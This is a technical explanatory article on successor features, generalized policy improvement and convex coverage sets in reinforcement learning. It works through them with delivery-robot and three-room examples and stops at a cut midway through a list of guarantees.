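# Successor features: value estimates that can be reweighted to new objectives

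## Rewards, value functions and why a trained agent's priorities are hard to change

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, a robot, or in some models an animal) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Most agents store a single score for each action they could take. Successor features split that score into a prediction of what will happen after the action and a list of weights for how much each outcome counts. When somebody changes the weights, the agent can compute new scores from the old predictions, and a companion rule, generalized policy improvement, uses the new scores to choose actions. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016), a DeepMind paper, set out both ideas in their present form. It built on the successor representation, which the computational neuroscientist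 Peter Dayan published in 1993 and which is now used both in engineering and as a model of brain function.

### States, rewards and Q-values

Researchers usually describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process. For a delivery robot in a small town, the *state* is the robot's situation, such as "at the depot", and an *action* is something it can do there, such as turning onto the bridge. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state. Turning onto the bridge might put the robot on the far bank nine times in ten and leave it waiting at a raised barrier the tenth time. At every step the environment gives the robot a *reward*, a number such as 10 for handing over a parcel or 0 for an empty stretch of road. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

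A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state; "at the depot, take the ring road" is a fragment of one. The *return* is the total reward from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a 10-point delivery two steps away contributes 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

The action-value function, Q, is the expected return after taking a given action in a given state and following a fixed policy from then on. The value of a state, V, is the expected return from following the policy from that state. If Q is 10 for leaving the depot by the ring road and 8 for leaving by the back lane, a robot that always takes the action with the highest Q takes the ring road. This is called acting greedily. Acting greedily on one policy's Q-values gives a new policy at least as good as the old one. Under certain conditions, repeatedly computing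 Q for the new policy and acting greedily on it leads to an optimal policy.

Agents rarely know Q at the start, so they estimate it from experience, and the usual tool is the *temporal-difference (TD) error*:

δ = r + γQ(next state, next action) − Q(state, action)

Say the robot's estimate for an action is 6. It takes the action, collects no reward, and arrives somewhere with an estimate of 8. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 6 = 1.2, so the old estimate was too low and the learner raises it by some fraction of 1.2. Q-learning, the standard algorithm of this kind, plugs in the best-scoring next action whether or not the robot takes it. (Brief bursts of activity in midbrain dopamine neurons resemble this error, and much of the neuroscience later on starts from that resemblance.)

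### Why Q belongs to one reward

Suppose the robot's designer defines the reward as a weighted sum of speed and energy, where the energy term is minus one for each unit of energy spent. The robot trains with speed weighted 1 and energy weighted 0, and ends up with the two numbers above: 10 for the ring road and 8 for the back lane. Electricity then becomes expensive, and the operator wants to raise the energy weight to 0.5.

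Q-values learned for speed alone don't determine which route is best once energy use also counts. Suppose a robot's speed-only Q-values are 10 for the ring road and 8 for the lane in each of two imaginary towns, and the new objective subtracts half a point per unit of energy. In the first town, both routes use 4 units, so the new scores are 8 and 6 and the ring road stays best. In the second, the ring road is hilly and uses 8 units while the lane uses 2, so the new scores are 6 and 7 and the lane is best. Any calculation that uses only the two Q-values must choose the same route in both towns, so it will be wrong in one of them. The Q-values contain no information about energy use because training gave it a weight of zero.

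Such shifts in priorities are common. Barreto and colleagues give the examples of an animal that values water and food differently as it becomes thirsty or hungry, and a manufacturer whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods change.

A small experiment shows the effect on a neural network. In *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features*, Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz (2026) trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which maps a picture of the world straight to Q-values, in a walled 12 × 12 grid with 84 free cells. The goal stayed in one cell for 250,000 steps, then moved to another, and then each location was repeated, while the walls stayed fixed. DQN learned the first goal but lost most of its return every time the goal moved, even when it moved back to a location DQN had already mastered. The same weights held the maze layout and the reward location, so DQN had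 no separate knowledge of the layout to keep. The experiment used one small maze and five training runs per method, and the agents that coped well had privileged information about the layout. DQN's losses don't depend on the comparison with those agents, but the experiment is weak evidence of how much better another method would do on equal terms.

### Looking up and planning

Methods that store Q directly are *model-free*. Choosing an action takes little computation, since the agent only looks up a few values and takes the largest. But these methods are slow to revise, because changing one reward changes the correct Q-values in every state from which the policy reaches that reward.

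*Model-based* methods instead store the immediate result of each action and the reward in each state. The agent computes values from these when it needs them. If saving energy becomes more important, the robot edits the rewards and plans again; if a bridge closes, it edits one transition. The drawback is that planning takes a lot of computation at decision time. Value iteration, the textbook planning method, sweeps over all states repeatedly, and each sweep takes a number of steps proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, about 28,000 for a maze of 84 cells and four actions. Simulating every possible future takes even more, since the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. The model also has to be accurate. In the survey *Predictive representations*, Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) judged that model-based methods had done well in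 games like Go and chess but had only limited success more widely. That judgement is now dated. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes learned models of the environment as a popular and promising route to general agents.

Model-free and model-based agents are also less distinct than textbooks suggest. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found internal plans in a model-free agent trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and showed that interfering with those plans changed what the agent did. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent does reasonably well at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, the environment's transition probabilities can be recovered from its policy alone. This is done by offering the agent either-or choices between goals and observing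 which it pursues. The recovered model gets more accurate as the agent handles longer sequences of goals.

The theorem doesn't help with the delivery robot, because it needs an agent that already accepts many different goals, and the robot has learned to serve one. Richens and colleagues also proved that nothing useful about the transitions can be recovered from agents that are good only at immediate, one-step goals. The information comes from competence across many goals, and a Q-function for a single reward covers only one.

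### Dayan's middle way

The successor representation stores something between a finished score and a full model. Start from the value of a state, which is a sum over time: the reward now, plus γ times the reward one step later, and so on. Dayan's rearrangement groups the same terms by place. Every visit to the customer's door pays the same amount, so one can add up the discounted visits to the door first and multiply by the payment once. Doing this for every state gives a table M, where M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when the agent starts in s and follows a fixed policy:

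M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

The symbol 1(·) equals one when the statement inside it is true and zero otherwise. Value then falls out as visits times reward per state:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′), summed over all states s′

The table M satisfies a recursion of the same form as the one behind the TD error. The visits expected from s are the present visit to s plus γ times the visits expected from the next state. TD methods can therefore learn M without a model or a reward. Each step produces a list of errors, one for each state the agent might have visited, instead of a single error.

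A robot on a one-way road with three stops shows the arithmetic. It leaves the depot, crosses a hill, reaches the customer, and the trip ends. With γ = 0.9 the table is:

| Starting from | Depot | Hill | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Hill | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Customer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

By the recursion, the first row equals one visit to the depot now plus 0.9 times the second row, the hill's. This count includes the present visit, as in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017). Carvalho and colleagues start counting one step later, which changes the numbers but not the argument. If the reward is 10 at the customer and 0 at the other stops, the three values are 8.1, 9 and 10.

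Suppose the operator now subtracts 2 points for the energy spent on the hill. The robot changes one entry in its list of rewards and multiplies again. The depot comes to 0.9 × (−2) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.3, the hill to 7, and the customer stays at 10. All three values are correct before the robot moves. A model-free robot that stores only the old values of 8.1, 9 and 10 has to drive the route to correct them. Even if it replaces each old estimate completely with the new one, its first trip corrects only the hill, because it updated the depot using the hill's old value of 9. The second trip corrects the depot. If the hill were twenty stops from the depot, ordinary one-step TD learning would take twenty-one trips to correct the depot's value.

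The table does not adjust as easily when the road changes. Suppose the charge is back to zero but a landslide closes the road beyond the hill, so trips end there. After being placed on the hill a few times, the robot learns that it can no longer reach the customer from there, and the hill's row becomes 0, 1, 0. The depot's row still lists 0.81 visits to the customer, so the depot still scores 8.1 when its true value is zero, and the robot sets off on a delivery it cannot make. Only a fresh trip from the depot repairs that row, because the table stores long-run totals and not the individual steps behind them.

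Russek and colleagues tested both cases in simulated mazes modelled on the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments with rats. Their agent first wandered at random and learned M. They then placed it repeatedly at a rewarded spot, without letting it travel there. On the first test from the start position, its values already traced the shortest path to the reward, while the values of a model-free learner with one step of lookahead gave no guidance. When they blocked the usual path and showed the agent the barrier from close up, it still headed for the barrier from the start position. A planner with a full model took the detour. According to Russek and colleagues, a method that fails one of these tests fails it whatever the learning rate or other settings, so the failure comes from what the agent stores.

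### The old policy inside the table

M counts visits under one policy, so the values it gives for a new reward are exact for that policy, but a different policy may be best under the new reward. Suppose there is a warehouse on a side road off the hill that the robot's route never takes. The depot's row has a zero for the warehouse, so a reward of a thousand points there would add nothing to the depot's value.

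Russek and colleagues also tested this. After their agent had learned routes to one reward, they put a larger one elsewhere in the maze and let the agent learn about that spot directly. When it started from the original position again, it still headed for the smaller reward. Replaying 10,000 remembered steps, each time updating towards the action that looked best under the new rewards, fixed the problem, but the agent then needed extra computation to adapt, much as a planner does.

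An agent's behaviour while it is learning can help or hurt it later. In *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) found that simulated agents learned faster if their earlier, unrewarded exploration had led to the future reward site than if they had explored at random. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues illustrate a problem with random exploration using a mouse that can reach a piece of cheese through a narrow corridor between walls of lava. A mouse moving at random would usually burn before it reached the cheese, so values computed for the random policy are negative throughout the corridor. A mouse acting on those values never enters, although walking straight through is safe. Carvalho and colleagues call the recomputed values a good first guess, which seems fair as long as the old and new rewards call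 for broadly similar behaviour.

The other limit is the size of the table of visits, which needs one entry for every pair of states. If the table also tracks actions, the 84-cell maze has 336 state-action pairs, so the table needs 112,896 entries. A robot with a camera has no list of states from which to build such a table. Successor features avoid this problem by counting the few quantities that the reward depends on, such as energy spent, instead of visits to every location.

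## How successor features and generalized policy improvement work

Successor features start from an assumption about the reward: on every step it equals a weighted sum of a few measurable quantities. These quantities are the *reward features*, with the symbol φ ("phi"), and the numbers that say how much each one counts are the *reward weights*, w:

r = φ·w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … 

The delivery robot's objective already has this form. Its features are speed and energy, with each unit of energy counted as −1, and the operator's new preference changed w from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5). *Reweighting* means changing only w while the town and the features stay the same.

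How restrictive the assumption is depends on the list of features. It always holds for a single reward because, as Barreto and colleagues note, the reward itself can serve as a feature. But a robot with only that feature can only rescale its old objective. A separate feature for every possible transition covers every possible reward, but requires a table like Dayan's, with 28,224 features for the 84-cell maze with four actions. A useful list is between these extremes, short but able to cover the rewards an operator might plausibly want. A bonus for delivering a parcel and a letter on the same trip isn't a weighted sum of parcels and letters, so somebody has to add it as a separate feature before training.

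### From rewards to scores

Write π for the fixed policy behind a set of Q-values. Replacing each reward in Q by φ·w gives:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

= E[ φ₀·w + γφ₁·w + γ²φ₂·w + … ]

= E[ φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + … ]·w

= ψ(s, a)·w

The third line follows because w is the same at every step and in every state, so it can be moved outside the sum. The term left in the brackets, ψ ("psi"), is the action's *successor features*, which are the expected discounted totals of each reward feature. All the features share one discount factor, and the score assumes that the current weights will never change.

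Each entry of ψ is an ordinary Q-value with one feature in place of the reward. *The Option Keyboard* (2021) expresses the Q-function for a combined reward as a weighted sum of such Q-functions, one per feature. A robot with two features therefore stores two Q-functions, while a standard agent stores one.

In the hilly town from before, ψ is (10, −8) for the ring road and (8, −2) for the back lane. Taking the dot product of each with w = (1, 0.5) gives 6 and 7, so the robot can tell that the lane is better without driving anywhere. Scoring a known policy under new weights is called *generalized policy evaluation* (GPE). *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) does the same with Dayan's table.

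As with that table, the new scores are exact only for the old policy. The lane scores 7 if the robot then drives as it did when only speed mattered.

### Learning ψ and w

Like Dayan's table, ψ obeys a recursion, known as a Bellman equation, in which the features of the present step replace the present visit:

ψ(s, a) = E[ φ + γψ(s′, π(s′)) ]

So any method that learns Q can learn ψ, with features in place of rewards. The TD error becomes a list with one error per feature:

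δᵢ = φᵢ + γψᵢ(s′, a′) − ψᵢ(s, a)

Say the robot's estimate for the lane is (8, −2). Its first stretch of driving yields features (1, −1) and ends somewhere with an estimate of (9, −0.5). With γ = 0.9, the errors are 1 + 8.1 − 8 = 1.1 for speed and −1 − 0.45 + 2 = 0.55 for energy. Multiplying them by the weights (1, 0.5) and adding gives 1.375, the same TD error that a standard agent would compute from the combined reward. The separate errors for speed and energy can't be recovered from that single number.

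An operator who knows what they want can simply write w down. Otherwise the agent estimates it by regression, looking for the weights that best predict the rewards it receives. After each step it applies

w ← w + α(r − φ·w)φ

where α is a small step size. Suppose the true energy weight is 0.5, the estimate is 0 and α is 0.1. A stretch that uses 2 units of energy has a feature of −2 and brings a reward of −1, against a prediction of 0. The estimate moves to 0.2, after another such stretch to 0.32, then to 0.392, and so on towards 0.5. This is a much easier problem than learning Q, because the answer to each prediction arrives at once and no estimate depends on another estimate further down the road.

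Barreto and colleagues combined both parts in an algorithm called SFQL, a relative of Q-learning for agents that face one set of weights after another:

1. Keep a separate ψ for each task so far, along with that task's weights.
2. In the present state, multiply every stored ψ for every action by the current w and take the action with the highest product. Now and then (15 percent of the time in their first experiment) take a random action instead.
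3. Observe the reward, the features and the next state, and adjust w by the regression rule.
4. Move the current task's ψ towards φ + γψ(s′, a′), where a′ is the best-scoring action in the next state.
5. If the winning score in step 2 came from an older task's ψ, update that one too, choosing a′ by the older task's own weights.
6. When the task changes, store the current ψ and start the new one from a copy of it.

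Without step 5, a stored ψ that gives the highest value in the comparison only because its estimate is too high would keep being selected. The old weights are enough to work out what the old policy would do next, so the agent can keep refining its predictions for that policy while following a different one.

Extra features take more memory and arithmetic but add little to the experience an agent needs. Peng (2026), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data*, proved this for agents that learn a table of predictions about a fixed policy from a single stream of experience. The number of steps needed grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ), the inverse square of the acceptable error, and how rarely the agent visits its least-visited state. It grows only logarithmically with the number of features, provided that every step updates the predictions for all features.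 The discount factor γ matters far more, since raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the cubed term by a thousand. Peng's proof doesn't cover neural networks.

The features φ must stay fixed. If an agent learns φ from data and later revises it, every stored ψ still predicts totals of the old features, which the agent no longer uses.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Barreto and colleagues acknowledged that the split between ψ and w had precedents. Besides Dayan's table, they cite Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 work on inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward from behaviour), where value functions sometimes take the same form. Richard Sutton and colleagues proposed in 2011 that an agent's knowledge could consist of many predictions, each about the discounted total of some signal. Each entry of ψ is one such prediction, and successor features add a reason to choose signals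 based on whether they help to reconstruct rewards. Two groups had also trained neural networks to learn φ, ψ and w together.

The closest earlier method, by Neville Mehta and colleagues in 2008, stored old policies with their feature totals and reused them when the weights changed. It assumed that the environment always reveals φ and w, and it measured each policy by one overall number, so the agent picked a stored policy at the start and kept to it. Daniel Bernstein had proposed reusing old policies in 1999, but his method had to relearn their values from scratch for each task. Barreto and colleagues added a rule for choosing again among the stored policies at every step, and proved that this is safe.

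### Choosing among stored policies

An agent that has trained on several weightings has several policies π₁, π₂, … and a ψ for each. After a reweighting, *generalized policy improvement* (GPI) looks at every action, finds the best score that any stored policy gives it, and takes the action whose best score is highest:

π(s) = the action a that maximizes maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a)·w

(The same initials also stand for *generalized policy iteration*, the ordinary back-and-forth between evaluating one policy and improving it, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats as one of the field's central patterns. The two ideas are different.)

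With ten stored policies, four actions and five features, choosing an action by this rule takes 200 multiplications, less than a hundredth of the computation in one sweep of planning in the 84-cell maze. GPI doesn't need the reward to be a weighted sum of features. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) defines it for any reward function. The weighted sum matters because it lets the agent compute the scores with very little arithmetic. Without it, as Barreto and colleagues point out, an agent would have to evaluate each old policy again under the new reward, and might as well use that computation to improve a single policy several times.

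By the GPI theorem, if the scores are exact, the new policy does at least as well as every stored policy, from every state and after every first action:

Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

This isn't obvious, because each score assumes that the agent will follow one stored policy from the next state onwards, but the agent chooses again at the next state and may switch. The highest scores taken together usually aren't the values of any one policy, so the agent could seem to be pursuing total rewards it can never collect.

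Switching between stored policies by GPI does at least as well, in expectation, as following any one of them. Let Qmax(s, a) be the highest score that any stored policy gives action a in state s. Suppose the agent takes action a in s, makes one GPI choice in the next state s′, and then receives the Qmax value of that choice. GPI picks the action with the highest Qmax in s′, so this value is at least Qmax for the action that a stored policy i would take there, which is at least policy i's own score for that action. So the agent's expected total is at least what it would get by taking a and then following policy i. This holds for every stored policy, so the total is at least Qmax(s, a). By the same comparison, a second GPI choice can't lower the total, and neither can any later one. In the limit the agent makes every choice by GPI, and the total is the new policy's value, which is therefore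 at least Qmax(s, a).

Real scores contain errors. If every stored score is within ε of the truth, the guarantee weakens by a fixed amount:

Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

In the proof, each GPI choice can lose up to (1 + γ)ε. The discounted losses over all future steps add up to (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ), and converting estimated scores back to true ones adds one more ε, for a total of 2ε/(1 − γ). An error of 0.1 can therefore lower the score by 2 points with γ = 0.9 and by 20 with γ = 0.99. Barreto and colleagues note that ordinary improvement of a single policy has the same bound. With GPI, though, ε has to cover the worst error among all the stored policies, and storing more policies gives more chances for GPI to choose an action because its value was badly overestimated. For a given error in ψ, doubling w doubles ε.

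### A building with three rooms

A small example with no errors and no discounting illustrates the theorem. A robot collects parcels and letters, and each pair below gives the number of parcels, then letters. The robot starts in room A and has two steps. The left door yields (8, 0) and the right door yields (0, 6). Both lead to room B, where the robot can take (2, 0) or (0, 8). The middle door yields nothing and leads to room C, where the robot can take (9, 0), (0, 13) or (8, 12).

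The robot first trains on parcels alone, with w = (1, 0). The best plan is to go left and take the two parcels in B, which gives ψ = (10, 0). Room C would give at most nine parcels. The robot then trains on letters alone, with w = (0, 1), and learns to go right and take the eight letters, which gives ψ = (0, 14). Room C would give at most thirteen letters.

Now the operator decides that parcels and letters count equally, so w = (1, 1). The parcel policy scores 10 and the letter policy 14. But the robot has also learned ψ for the doors that each policy would not take, and GPI compares all of them:

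| Door out of A | Then follow the parcel policy | Then follow the letter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Left | (10, 0), score 10 | (8, 8), score 16 |
| Right | (2, 6), score 8 | (0, 14), score 14 |
| Middle | (9, 0), score 9 | (0, 13), score 13 |

The highest score is 16, so the robot goes left. In B the options score 2 and 8, and it takes the letters. It ends up with (8, 8), worth 16, by a route neither stored policy takes. If it had chosen one policy at the start, as in Mehta and colleagues' method, it would have got 14.

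The best possible result is 20, from taking (8, 12) in room C. GPI misses it because the scores it computes in room A for the middle door assume that the robot will follow one of its stored policies from then on. The parcel policy would take (9, 0) in room C and the letter policy (0, 13), so the door scores 9 and 13. If the robot were placed in room C, GPI would take (8, 12), because with one step left each option's score is just the total of its contents: 9, 13 or 20. Alver and Precup (2021) point out in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates* that GPI can select an action that none of the stored policies would select in that state, as it would here.

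GPI also misses the best choice when the weights are unequal. Room C is best whenever a letter is worth more than a sixth of a parcel and less than four parcels. But with positive weights GPI never picks the middle door, because ten parcels are always worth more than nine, and fourteen letters more than thirteen.

GPI guarantees a score at least as high as that of the better stored policy, which here is 14. It can score higher by combining parts of different policies, as it did when it went left for the parcels and then took the letters. It doesn't guarantee how close the result will be to the best possible one. For this reason, Alver and Precup write that the guarantee "does not say much". It doesn't specify how large the improvement will be, and an agent with weak stored policies may only match them. Choosing good policies to store is a separate problem.

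The robot could find room C in at least three ways, each of which takes more work than GPI alone. One is to learn ψ for its new GPI policy, including what happens after the middle door. That policy takes (8, 12) in C, so the middle door's score in A would rise to 20 and the next round of GPI would choose it. This is ordinary learning, and the robot has to go through the door to do it.

The robot could also use a model of the environment to plan ahead. In *Multi-Step Generalized Policy Improvement by Leveraging Approximate Models*, Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023) let the agent look h steps ahead and apply GPI only to the states it could reach by then. In the building, one step is enough, because the robot can use the model to see that the middle door leads to C, where the best score is 20. But the model may be wrong. In Alegre and colleagues' version of the theorem, looking further ahead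 reduces the influence of errors in the stored scores and increases the influence of errors in the model. With γ = 0.9 and ten steps, score errors count for only 35 percent as much as under plain GPI, while the model's per-step error is multiplied by about 6.5.

In *Successor Feature Sets*, Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021) compute the totals achievable under all possible policies at once, instead of using a fixed list of policies. For room A, these totals are seven pairs and their mixtures, and finding the best choice for any weights takes one multiplication per pair. But the method needs an accurate model, and they say their implementation doesn't scale to large, unknown environments.

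### How near the new weights are to the old ones

The GPI theorem compares the new policy with the stored ones. Barreto and colleagues proved a second theorem that compares it with the best possible policy, on the condition that each stored policy is optimal for the weights it trained on. Let wⱼ be the stored weights, φmax the largest length that the feature vector can have on any step, and ε the error in the scores as before. Then

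loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × ( φmax × minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε )

where the loss is the best achievable value minus the GPI policy's value, and minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance from the new weights to the nearest stored ones.

If two rewards never differ by more than δ on a single step, the value of any fixed policy differs by at most δ/(1 − γ) between them, and so does the best achievable value. A policy that is optimal for one reward therefore loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) on the other, because the two differences add. For two sets of weights, δ is at most φmax times the distance between them. Up to the error term, GPI does at least as well as the nearest stored policy, so that policy's bound also applies to GPI.

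This matches the intuition that an agent should do well on a task that resembles one it knows, but the bound is often too loose to be useful. Suppose γ = 0.9, φmax = 1, the scores are exact and the distance is 0.5. The bound then allows a loss of 20 × 0.5 = 10. If w has length 1, the reward at each step is at most 1, so the largest possible return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. When rewards are never negative, even a policy that collects nothing satisfies the bound. A distance of 0.5 is only a moderate change in priorities, equivalent to an angle of about 29 degrees between two weight vectors of length 1.

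To guarantee a loss of at most 1 in this setting, the nearest stored weights would have to lie within 0.05 of the new ones. With two features and no negative weights, 16 evenly spread policies would be enough, but ten features would require more than three billion. Alver and Precup conclude that, by this theorem, only a policy for every possible w would guarantee optimality in general. Other arguments, based on the totals that policies can achieve rather than the distance between weights, require only a finite list of policies.

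The bound is even looser in the three-room building, where it is about 58 and the actual loss is 4. The two-step version of the argument replaces 1/(1 − γ) with 2, the nearest stored weights are at distance 1, and the longest feature vector, (8, 12), has length 14.4.

The theorem's bound is loose partly because it depends on the distance between weight vectors, and two vectors can be far apart even when they have the same best policy. For example, doubling every weight doesn't change the best policy, but w = (2, 0) is at distance 1 from a stored (1, 0). With γ = 0.9, the bound on the loss is then 20, although the true loss is zero. Rescaling the weights before measuring the distance fixes this.

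*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) bounds what an agent loses by optimizing a slightly wrong reward, for example because the regression for w was inaccurate. The loss is at most the largest error in the reward times the difference between the discounted visits of the truly optimal policy and those of the policy the agent chose. With γ = 0.9, a policy's discounted visits add up to 10, so two policies that never visit the same states differ by 20, and a reward error of 0.5 again gives 10. If the two policies share nine tenths of their visits from every starting state, the difference is 2 and the loss is at most 1. A bad estimate of w is therefore harmless if the agent still behaves as the optimal policy would. The agent can't compute this bound in advance, because it would need to know the optimal policy already.

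The results so far assume that the environment stays the same. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends the second theorem to tasks that also differ in their transition probabilities, but the guarantee weakens quickly as those probabilities change. The bound adds two terms that depend on κ, a limit on the total change in next-state probabilities. With γ = 0.9, features and weights of length 1, and no change in the weights, the two terms sum to 2,000κ. They reach 10, the largest possible return, when a quarter of one percent of the probability has moved from one next state to another. The larger term depends on the stored policy whose training environment differed most from the present one, because any stored policy can supply the highest score. The method did much better than the bound suggests in a 3 × 4 grid where the chance of slipping and the penalty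 for each step both varied. Its actions matched the optimal ones in 93.6 percent of states on average.

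## Which policies an agent must store to handle every weighting

GPI can only use the policies the agent has stored. The robot in the three-room building had one policy for parcels and one for letters, and with equal weights it collected (8, 8) when (8, 12) was possible. There are infinitely many weightings, so nobody can train a policy for each, but many weightings share the same best policy. Researchers in *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, which studies agents whose reward is a list of objectives instead of one number, had already worked out which policies are enough and how to find them.

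### Two names for one problem

In the multi-objective setting the environment returns a vector at every step, such as speed and (negative) energy use. A policy's value is then also a vector, with one expected discounted total per objective. If the objectives are the reward features φ, this vector is ψ by definition, because both are the expected sum φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, used this identity to connect successor features with multi-objective learning, two areas of research that had mostly developed separately. Any algorithm that learns ψ also learns multi-objective values, and vice versa. Successor-feature methods can therefore use multi-objective techniques to decide which policies to store, and multi-objective methods can use GPI.

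The equivalence holds only when the objectives are combined as a weighted sum. According to *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026), researchers have since tried to get past that limit in different ways. Those who work on successor features keep the weighted sum and look for richer features, while those who work on multi-objective learning usually keep a short list of objectives chosen by an expert and allow other ways of combining them.

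### The policies that can be best

The robot can leave the building with seven different totals of parcels and letters: (10, 0), (9, 0), (8, 8), (2, 6), (8, 12), (0, 13) and (0, 14). Nobody who likes both items would choose (8, 8), since (8, 12) has as many parcels and more letters. Similarly, (8, 12) rules out (2, 6), (10, 0) rules out (9, 0), and (0, 14) rules out (0, 13). The three that remain form the *Pareto front*, the set of totals that no other policy matches on every objective and beats on at least one.

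A *convex coverage set* contains a best policy for every linear weighting, but it needn't include every policy that is best for some weighting. If two routes through the building both ended with (10, 0), they would be equally good under any weights, and the robot would need only one of them. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) distinguishes this set from the larger convex hull, which includes both routes if they are best for some weighting. Roijers (2015), in *Efficient Methods for Multi-Objective Decision-Theoretic Planning*, adds that the coverage set is typically much easier to compute than the Pareto front.

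The methods below assume that weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so w = (1, 1) becomes (1/2, 1/2), which has the same best policy.

If the stored policies form a convex coverage set, GPI is optimal for every weighting of this kind. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva prove this by noting that GPI does at least as well as the best stored policy, and that the set already contains an optimal policy for each weighting. The guarantee covers only the starting states the set was built for. If the set was built for a robot that starts in room A, the robot may need a policy outside the set when it starts somewhere else.

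### Finding the set step by step

*Optimistic linear support* builds a convex coverage set by training on one carefully chosen weighting after another. Diederik Roijers developed it in a PhD thesis, *Multi-objective decision-theoretic planning*, and Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva adapted it to successor features. It works as follows:

1. Train a policy for each objective alone.
2. Find the *corner weights*, where the best stored policy changes from one to another.
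3. For each corner, work out a ceiling on the score that any policy could reach there, and train next where the ceiling is furthest above the best stored score.
4. If training finds a better policy, store it and work out the new corners. Stop when every corner has been tried.

In the building, the first two runs give (10, 0) and (0, 14). The parcel policy scores 10w₁ and the letter policy 14w₂, so they tie at the corner w = (7/12, 5/12), where both score 5.83. The runs also showed that no policy collects more than 10 parcels or 14 letters, so no policy can score above 7/12 × 10 + 5/12 × 14 = 11.67 there. The method is called "optimistic" because this ceiling assumes that one policy might collect both maximums.

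Training at the corner finds the policy (8, 12), which scores 9.67 there. This policy ties with the parcel policy where 10w₁ = 8w₁ + 12w₂, at (6/7, 1/7), and with the letter policy where 14w₂ = 8w₁ + 12w₂, at (1/5, 4/5). One training run at each of these two new corners finds nothing better, so the algorithm stops.

| Run | Weights (parcels, letters) | Best stored score | Ceiling | Best policy found | Its score |
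|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | none | none | (10, 0) | 10 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | none | (0, 14) | 14 |
| 3 | (7/12, 5/12) | 5.83 | 11.67 | (8, 12) | 9.67 |
| 4 | (6/7, 1/7) | 8.57 | 9.89 | nothing better | 8.57 |
| 5 | (1/5, 4/5) | 11.20 | 12.51 | nothing better | 11.20 |

Three policies therefore cover every non-negative weighting. The parcel policy is best when parcels have more than 6/7 of the weight, the letter policy is best when they have less than 1/5, and going to room C is best in between. Each policy's range has no gaps because, as *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) proves for any number of objectives, a policy that is best under two weightings is also best under every mixture of them. With all three policies stored, GPI picks the middle door under equal weights, which it never did with two.

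Checking the corners is enough because every policy's score is a straight-line function of the weights. Between two neighbouring corners, one policy is the best of those stored, so the amount by which any undiscovered policy beats it also changes in a straight line and is largest at one of the corners. If nothing beats the stored policies at either corner, nothing beats them in between. With more objectives, the stretches between corners become flat-sided regions, and the same argument applies.

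The ceilings also let an operator stop early. After the third run, the ceiling was 1.31 above the best stored score at both remaining corners. An operator willing to lose up to 1.31 points under the least favourable weights could have skipped the last two runs.

The guarantee doesn't extend to negative weights. If the operator wanted to avoid both items equally, with w = (−1, −1), the best of the three stored policies would score −10, while going right and then taking two parcels would score −8. GPI finds that route here because the robot also has successor features for going right and then following the parcel policy, but no theorem guarantees that it will.

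### Training where GPI already helps

The ceiling is valid only if each training run found the best policy for its weights. If the parcel run had stopped too soon, with a policy that collects the nine parcels in room C, the ceilings would be calculated as if no policy could collect ten. Later runs could then train on the wrong weights.

Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, replaced the ceiling with a floor. At each corner their method compares the value of the GPI policy with the value of the best single stored policy, and trains next where the difference is largest:

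next w = the corner weight that maximizes v_GPI(w) − maxᵢ vᵢ(w)

At the weighting (7/12, 5/12), with only the parcel and letter policies stored, GPI goes left and then takes the letters. It collects (8, 8) and scores 8, which is 2.17 more than the best stored policy's 5.83. This difference is the floor on the improvement from training a new policy. The ceiling-based estimate is 5.83, and the actual improvement is 3.83. The agent can already achieve the floor by choosing among its stored policies, so a new policy trained from there should do at least that well.

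A corner with a floor of zero can still lead to an improvement. At the last two corners in the building, both the floor and the true improvement are zero, but in another building, trying a corner with a floor of zero could reveal a room like C. The method therefore tries every corner before it stops and uses the floor only to decide the order.

Alegre and colleagues proved three guarantees for this method:

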